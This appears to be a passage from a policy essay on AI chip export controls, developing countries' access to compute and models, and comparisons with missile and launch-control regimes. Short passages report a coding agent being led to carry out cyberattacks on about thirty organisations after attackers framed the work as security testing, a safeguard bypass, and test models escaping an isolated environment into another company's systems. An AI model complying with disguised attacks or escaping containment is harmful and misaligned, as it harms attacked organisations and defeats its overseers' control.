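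Bangladesh's request for concessional compute is the closest to a request for chips, though Bangladesh's problem is the price. Algeria's minister was the most critical of dependency, saying that only two countries were shaping AI while the rest followed. Brazil's ambassador agreed that perhaps only two countries could master every layer of the technology, but concluded that the others should instead concentrate on a few critical layers, diversify their suppliers and negotiate case by case. Four months later, the United States imposed licensing on Brazil, which can only have strengthened his argument for having more than one supplier.

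Interests also differ on data. South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed treating training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries could control who collects it and share in the proceeds. Many of them already have such data, unlike chips. But another common complaint in Geneva was that foreign models work poorly in these countries' languages, and a country that restricts its data may make this worse.

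Developing countries also want a say in the rules. Bangladesh wanted the least developed countries to be "co-authors" of AI governance, and the Group of 77 insisted that the UN should have the central role. The group's members already have an equal vote in the General Assembly, where they are a large majority. Their votes have produced resolutions, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security and the Chinese commerce ministry can decide what their countries export without the Assembly's consent.

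The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, included computing power among the "persistent divides" in their summary and called for "access to relevant technologies and resources" (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). They recorded no specific offer of chips among the areas of convergence. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

### The case for restricting chips

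Supporters of the controls point out that nobody can tell from a chip what it will be used for. A data centre used to translate textbooks can also train a model to find flaws in software, plan military operations or analyse surveillance footage. A buyer can switch between these uses without moving any equipment, so an assurance given at the time of sale is hard to check later.

China shares the American concern about misuse. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing because they could make cyberattacks much more powerful. China's commerce ministry gave misuse as one reason for its own proposed controls, and mentioned systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. China objects to being denied chips, but its ministry evidently accepts that a government may withhold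 dual-use AI technology for security reasons.

There is also some evidence that the controls work. According to AsiaOne, they have so far helped to keep the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. The effect of the controls is difficult to separate from that of the Americans' earlier start and larger budgets. Still, the trouble Chinese companies take to rent chips abroad suggests that access to them matters.

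The risk of diversion is the argument for chip restrictions that bears most directly on developing countries. Advanced chips are small and valuable, and a company in an unrestricted country can resell them or rent them out. Lawmakers in Washington are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation of suspected chip diversion in Singapore that involved Nvidia (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)). If the United States controlled sales only to China, traders would have a strong incentive to set up in neighbouring countries. The requests in Geneva did not deal with this problem, and neither of the Group of 77's statements, in May and July, assured suppliers that chips would stay where they were sold.

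The last argument is that developing countries can benefit from AI without owning the chips. The US government says it is committed to "global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). American companies may still sell AI services in nearly every developing country, and they may build data centres in Brazil and Thailand without a licence.

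This is a reasonable argument about access to AI products, but it doesn't justify every feature of the November rule. The exemption for American companies has a security rationale, because BIS can punish them more easily if they break the rules. It also gives them an advantage over local competitors in countries large enough to have them. A Brazilian university that wants its own cluster for climate research poses little danger, yet it has to apply for a licence because of what other buyers might do. The rule is too new for anyone to know how heavy that burden will be, which will depend on how quickly BIS decides and how often it refuses.

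### Using chips that someone else owns

El Salvador is the best example of a country that gets civilian benefits from AI without owning much compute. Its vice-president told the Geneva session that the government had distributed over 1.2 million laptops and tablets and used Google's classroom software in its public schools. It had also arranged free use of xAI's models to give each pupil an AI tutor. A telemedicine service that he described as an AI platform had carried out 1.6 million consultations in about six months. The government's own figures for these flagship projects measure use, not whether pupils learned more or patients recovered sooner. But they show that a small country can deploy AI widely in a few years on foreign companies' chips.

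Renting is also far cheaper than buying for occasional work. Suppose a health ministry wants to adapt an existing model to a local language, and the job takes 64 H100s for a week:

64 chips × 168 hours × $3 an hour ≈ $32,000

Buying the same chips at $30,000 each would cost $1.9 million, before servers, electricity and staff. These prices are rough assumptions, but renting would still cost less even if they were considerably wrong. At $3 an hour, rent equals the price of the chip after 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of constant use, so a country with steady demand may want to buy its own.

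The other objection to renting is that the owner can cut off access. El Salvador's pupils depend on a free service from one company, which could end if the company's plans or American policy changed. Supporters of the controls prefer remote access to chip sales partly because it allows a customer to be cut off. Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research group on digital technology, told the Geneva session that some dependency is inevitable, and that what matters is whether a country can manage it on its own terms. She suggested that governments begin by building local capacity to test the systems they buy.

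The US government also promotes a larger version of the same arrangement. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support export packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications. Such a package could quickly provide working systems to a country with few engineers, but it would also tie the country to American suppliers at every layer, the opposite of the diversification Brazil's ambassador recommended. Some writers go further and propose offering AI access in return for safety commitments.

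Others want countries to share compute without depending on a single foreign supplier. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) proposes "compute coalitions", groups of interested countries that pool their resources. CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, published a civil society appeal for a public facility modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments fund jointly. A central hub would coordinate research centres and give innovators in developing countries access to compute. Either scheme would spread the cost, which is most countries' main problem. Both would still have to buy chips, and a shared data centre with users in many countries would need a convincing way to keep out barred users.

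AI use may be spreading more evenly than chip ownership. One speaker at the Dialogue put AI use at 27% in the global North and 15% in the South, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. That is a ratio of less than two to one, whereas most developing countries have no specialised AI data centre. The speaker presented the difference as a widening gap, which it may be.

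### Chinese models and China's draft controls

A country can also download a model and run it on its own machines. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can use the model without further help from the company. AsiaOne reports that Chinese models have become more widely used abroad because they are cheap and increasingly capable.

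Downloading a model takes far less compute than training one, but running it still requires chips. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 1.6 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 20 chips. Three standard eight-chip servers would be enough, and the chips would cost roughly $720,000. A university or ministry could afford that, though it could never have afforded to train the model. Smaller models run on a single chip. For countries without even one chip, CIPESA's appeal makes the fair point that open models often depend on private companies' infrastructure for hosting and distribution.

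How widely people use these models is hard to measure. Third World Network, an advocacy group, cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American models received about 93% of visits to the main AI websites in August 2025, and Chinese models around 6%. But website traffic doesn't include people running downloaded models on their own, and the figures are more than a year old.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and Chinese experts described it as the natural step for a country that now exports technology as well as importing it (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). Exporters have had to register certain transfers since that day, although the rules were not yet final then.

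*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine, sets out the thresholds. The restrictions cover a model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten best. BIS had used the same 10²⁶ figure in the Diffusion Rule, which would also have controlled the weights of unpublished models. BIS abolished that control in November 2026, a month after China proposed a similar one.

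The draft has two large exemptions. One is for access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which let other software use a model. The other is for technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. According to 荣, the second exemption would keep DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max available, but would not cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed and above the size threshold.

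The American and Chinese controls treat remote use in opposite ways:

| | United States, in force since November 2026 | China, draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main technology | Advanced chips | Advanced models, AI agents and computing clusters |
| Remote use | Licence for chips that would serve embargoed countries' companies above a threshold | Not covered |
| Model weights | No longer controlled | Restricted above the thresholds, unless already public |

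Someone who rents American chips can use them to train a new model, while someone who uses a Chinese model through a website gets only its answers. Both governments are more willing to let foreigners have the product than the means to make it. The Group of 77 complained about this position of "mere consumer", and China, which speaks alongside the group at the UN, would now help to maintain it.

For developing countries, the most important limit of the exemption is that it covers only models that are "already" public. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but a company could need permission to release a new model. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. The commerce ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source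 exports, so Beijing does not seem to want to end them.

China could still decide to limit foreign access to its models. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting such access to the most advanced ones. Trivium China, a research firm, observed that month that Washington was also moving to restrict the same models. A ministry that has built its services on a Chinese model could keep running its current version, but at the present pace of improvement that version would be out of date within a year or two.

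## Where the comparison between launchers and AI compute holds, and where it fails

Writers on AI policy usually compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this work, finds that they also draw on international bodies for aviation, climate science and particle physics. Comparisons with rockets seem rarer. In a footnote to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield lists the MTCR among regimes similar to his proposed agreement on chips. CISSM (2023), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, discusses missile and space controls alongside controls on newer technologies. Most of the comparison below is inferred from the records of launchers and AI compute, and any point taken from another author is attributed by name.

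### Telling civilian from dangerous use

Civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate by hardware alone in AI than in rocketry. A launcher needs a re-entry vehicle to serve as a missile, but a chip can go from civilian to dangerous work unchanged. Some proposals would build meters or locks into the chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of what a training run did are not yet good enough for governments to rely on.

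The amount of compute is a better guide. China's draft controls and the abandoned American rule both used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, about a fifth of its 8-bit maximum:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

That is 30,000 chips running for about three months. Adapting a model to a local language on 64 chips for a week would use about 1/6,500 of that compute, so nobody doing this would cross the threshold by accident.

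But a compute threshold goes out of date. A missile still needs 7.2 km/s to reach a target 10,000 km away, as it did in 1957. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of AI performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later with an eighth as many. A government that wants to stop models reaching a fixed level of danger must keep lowering its limit, and will eventually catch ordinary civilian work. A limit on training also does nothing to stop people misusing a finished model, which may take only a few dozen chips.

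Governments could also monitor how people use compute. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that cloud companies classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. This is a little like classifying a rocket by its flight path, except that only the data centre's operator can observe the workload.

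Observed use is a less reliable guide to purpose in AI than in rocketry. Satellite launches and missile tests follow different flight paths, but a cyberattack can look the same as a security test until somebody checks who authorised the activity. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the attackers got the model to comply by presenting the work as defensive security testing, and that it did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

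### Renting instead of owning

Buying remote access to AI resembles buying a satellite launch. The supplier keeps the chips and usually the weights, as a launch company keeps its rocket, and the buyer depends on the supplier.

Remote access to AI is a weaker safeguard for the supplier than selling launches, though, because a customer can use a rented model to attack a network but cannot turn a purchased launch into a missile. The supplier's government therefore has a reason to restrict the service itself, as the United States did in June 2026.

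On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Brookings explains that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time. The company understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Digital Policy Alert records that the department ended the controls on 30 June. Fable returned internationally the next day with tighter safeguards.

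A country that loses its launch provider keeps the satellites it already has in orbit, while one that loses its AI provider can lose the service the same day. But a country can replace an AI service faster than a launcher. Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors remained available, whereas a satellite operator may wait a long time for another rocket.

Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar comparison between AI and satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China responded by building Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored its older GLONASS. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same distrust to lead even allies to duplicate American AI. India's wish for its own launcher fits this pattern. But a navigation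 system remains useful for many years, while a frontier model falls behind in a year or two, so independence in AI costs more to maintain.

### How concentrated the suppliers are, and how fast substitutes appear

AI has fewer important suppliers than space launch. In 2002, a government that wanted a satellite launched could ask the Americans, Europeans, Russians or Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing an index of national AI programmes, report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that developers in those two countries made all of the top fifty models.

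Substitutes for finished models appear quickly. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls limited Chinese companies' compute but did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a highly competitive model at a far lower price. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judges that open Chinese models are now good enough for most business uses.

Open models are worse at the tasks that most worry governments. In July 2026 British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, a large open Chinese model, through a simulated attack on a company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. On 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws, it never achieved the most severe outcome, which the best closed models reached about twenty times. The American tests ran without some of the usual safeguards, so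 they measured what the models could do rather than what a customer would get. A developing country can therefore find a substitute for closed models most easily in civilian work, although it may also want the best models to defend its own networks.

Chips are much more like rocket engines. India first flew its own cryogenic engine successfully 23 years after signing a contract for Soviet ones. China has been trying to replace restricted chips and chipmaking machines since at least 2022, with far more money than India had, and past cases suggest that it will make progress. CISSM concludes that denial has slowed determined buyers of dual-use technology but rarely stopped them, and has encouraged them to develop their own. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) reaches a similar view of CoCom, the Western export control committee of the Cold War. It adds that such regimes tend to expand, which weakens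 enforcement and gives members more reason to defect.

### A rule about notice and a rule about denial

States that join the Hague Code agree to announce their launches, and the Code does not deny them anything. Chip controls are much more like the MTCR, since both set numerical thresholds and require licences, with a presumption of refusal for some items or buyers. The AI complaint therefore corresponds to India's complaint about its cryogenic engines, where suppliers withheld something, rather than to its complaint about the Code's wording.

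The chip rules are harder for outsiders to influence than the MTCR guidelines. MTCR members adopt their guidelines by consensus, and India eventually joined. The United States writes its chip rules alone and applies them to many chips made abroad, so Brazil and Indonesia have no equivalent body to join.

Under an AI version of the Hague Code, states would agree to announce large training runs, publish yearly totals and invite visitors to their data centres. These commitments would be easy to follow, and few governments could say that they kept technology from them. But they would probably achieve less than launch notices do. Other countries can check a launch notice with radar, whereas a training run gives no comparable signal. The best argument for launch notices, that they help avoid false alarms, also doesn't apply, because nobody will mistake a training run for an incoming warhead.

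### Offers of access in return for commitments

According to CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, the US arms control agency outlined two possible policies in the 1970s, before the MTCR existed. The government could help only countries that agreed to keep their rocket programmes peaceful, or it could organise export controls on missile technology. The MTCR was based on the second policy. In AI, export controls already exist, and several authors now propose also offering help in exchange for restraint.

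*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies use their hold on the chip supply to enforce safety rules and share AI's benefits. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. Dennis and colleagues survey many possible arrangements without recommending a single treaty.

| | O'Keefe | Belfield | Dennis and colleagues |
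|---|---|---|---|
| What is on offer | Subsidised model access, help adapting models, dedicated computing capacity, training, cash | Advanced chips | Resources such as compute, access to models, or a share of the money |
| What a state must do | Regulate frontier AI at home and help deny high-risk systems to non-members | Adopt certified regulation of frontier AI | Possibly join safety agreements, depending on the arrangement |
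| Who decides | Members negotiate standards; a central body and other members check compliance | An international AI agency certifies each state | Left to negotiation, in forums that include developing countries |
| What happens on breach | Risk of expulsion and loss of frontier chips and software | No certificate, no chip imports | Depends on the arrangement; a provider can withdraw cloud access |

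The incentives that the Code's drafters proposed, which were later deleted, drew complaints that they were vague and that they required states to give up a civilian capability. O'Keefe deals better with both complaints, though he does not fully answer the first. He would oblige the states that gain most from AI to contribute, while the drafters only asked suppliers to consider helping. He suggests that recipients lead in writing the list of benefits, but he names no amounts and admits that "we are far from understanding" what a fair scheme would look like. To address the second complaint, he would let members keep training frontier models if they met the safety standards, and would leave models without dangerous capabilities outside the rules.

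O'Keefe also wants benefits that a state cannot keep after breaking the agreement. This requirement favours remote access over chips and published weights, and so makes the recipient more dependent on the supplier. His safeguard against cheating by recipients would be hard to combine with protection against suppliers who change their minds.

Belfield's offer is the most concrete, since a government knows what a chip is worth. In return, the government would have to regulate AI development but not end it. The offer's weakness is that suppliers would be lifting a restriction they had imposed themselves. Dennis and colleagues warn that this is a form of coercion, in which leading states restrict a technology the market would otherwise have spread, then ease the restriction in return for concessions. A certificate might also work like India's membership of the MTCR, which removed an obstacle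 without obliging anyone to sell.

In their survey, Dennis and colleagues specify the kinds of benefit but not how much anyone would get. They recognise that the second complaint also applies to AI, since a ban on developing competing models, or a duty to use the provider's cloud, could undermine a country's ability to build anything of its own. They also point out that suppliers can break promises, and that a country that had planned around the benefits could end up worse off than before.

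The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) best answers the complaint about civilian capability. It would limit binding rules to extreme risks and leave nearly everything else to national governments. In return, countries would get shared regional compute and help adapting open models, which would be treated as public goods. Nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded, so this offer also reduces dependence. The proposal is still vague about how much compute anyone would share and who would pay.

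*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses access modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and proposes a gentler response to breaches, in which a first failure to comply would lead to compulsory remedies and closer monitoring. This would be far better than sudden expulsion for a country whose hospitals run on foreign AI.

Uppsala University (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which democratic states form their own AI developer. Members would get guaranteed access to its models and a say in how it trains and controls them. They would presumably contribute money, energy and chips, and would build a capability together instead of surrendering one. The cost rules out most developing countries. According to Reed's summary of an interview, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, puts it at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies.

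Some proposals would restrict the suppliers as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft that would bar every country from building AI far more capable than people. A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would also deny non-members the means of building it, and includes a procedure for settling disputes before members resort to "Protective Actions". These drafts would require countries to give up more than the other proposals would, but India would have found it harder to call a rule discriminatory if it bound the United States equally.

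The United Arab Emirates has already accepted conditions for access. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it agreed to American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. It probably helped that the offer was specific. But one of the main commitments was about China rather than AI safety, so a developing country might reasonably suspect that other offers of "safe" access would carry similar terms.

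### What rockets do not have in common with AI

The most serious objection to the comparison is that AI is general-purpose. A launcher puts things into orbit, while the same chips can serve a hospital, a bank and a weather office. O'Keefe raises this problem with his own nuclear analogy, since AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Refusing chips therefore does more civilian damage than refusing rocket engines, which strengthens the peaceful-use objection. But the range of uses also strengthens the suppliers' case, because it makes buyers harder to monitor.

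Another difference is that a country can download an open AI model but not a rocket. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, after the methods spread through academic papers and free software. Open models spread in the same way. An offer of access to a closed model is therefore worth only its advantage over the best free one, plus the cost of the chips to run it.

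Most developing countries are also not trying to train frontier models. Even *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which studies places with significant influence over AI, defines them partly by their lack of a frontier developer. India and Brazil were defending launchers they were building, whereas Bangladesh wants cheaper compute and would give up nothing by promising not to train the world's largest model.

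Finally, a dangerous AI system could harm people anywhere, whereas a missile threatens only those within its range. Dennis and colleagues note that poorer countries might suffer more because they have fewer resources to respond. These countries therefore have their own reasons to want safety rules, whether or not anyone pays them. But the most advanced training happens in the supplier states. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several models it was testing with reduced safeguards had got out of what it believed was an isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A promise by Nepal or Kenya to forgo large training runs would not prevent such an incident. Under the Hague Code, the United States and Russia are expected to give the same notices as every other subscribing state, and a fair AI agreement would have to restrain suppliers too.

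### A worked case: access in return for forgoing large training runs

Suppose a middle-income country spends $200 million a year on foreign AI services for its ministries, hospitals and universities. Suppliers offer it guaranteed access at half price for five years. In return it promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, at home or on rented chips, and pays $10 million a year for monitoring. These figures and those in the table are invented.

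At $3 per chip-hour, one run at the limit would cost about $210 million in rent, so the country could afford to try it once. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. If the country started at $210 million and kept that pace, five yearly runs would cost about $12 billion in total, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. The country was never going to spend that much, so it gives up very little by accepting the limit.

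The larger risk is that the suppliers break the guarantee. With cheap access, ministries would be tempted to build more of their services on this compute. Suppose moving those services elsewhere in a hurry, near the end of the five years, would cost $1,000 million. The country could reduce this to $200 million by spending $100 million on its own machines and keeping copies of open models ready to run.

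| $ million over five years | No fallback | Own machines and open models |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on access | 500 | 500 |
| Monitoring | −50 | −50 |
| Fallback | 0 | −100 |
| Net gain if access lasts | 450 | 350 |
| Cost of a sudden cut-off | −1,000 | −200 |
| Net result after a cut-off | −550 | 150 |

The country should refuse if it has no fallback and thinks a cut-off is more than 45% likely. With a fallback, it gains from accepting whether or not it is cut off. The fallback is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above one in eight, and after June 2026 a cautious government might well put it higher than that. The machines don't break the promise, because they are used to run models rather than train them.

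The country also keeps most of its AI industry, because local companies can adapt open models for a few million dollars each. This is the biggest difference from the launcher bargain, where a country that wanted a rocket industry had to refuse even free launches.

How the suppliers write the limit matters more than the discount. If they fix it at 10²⁶ operations, the country can build better models within it as methods improve. But the suppliers may want to keep forbidding the same level of capability. If the compute needed to reach that level halves every eight months, they would have to cut the limit about 180-fold over five years. The largest permitted run would then cost about $1.2 million, which a university could afford to exceed. The country would be giving up ordinary civilian research, as critics of the Code's incentives feared would happen with launchers. It should insist on a fixed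 limit, or on a right to leave if the suppliers change it.

Long agreements create a problem for the suppliers as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that agree to pause frontier AI while their compute keeps growing. Each year, a secret effort could catch up with the paused frontier faster, leaving less time to respond. In one example the agreement holds for 18.9 months, or 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. A country without large data centres is far from being able to mount such an effort. The United Arab Emirates is closer, because its planned campus could power millions of advanced chips. For the same reason, it would give up far more than a country without large data centres by promising not to train large models.

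In the example, suppliers give up $500 million in revenue for a promise that the country would probably have kept anyway. They would gain more from a promise to stop traders from reselling chips and to keep barred companies out of the country's data centres. That would address the suppliers' main worry about chips in developing countries without requiring the country to give up any civilian use of AI.
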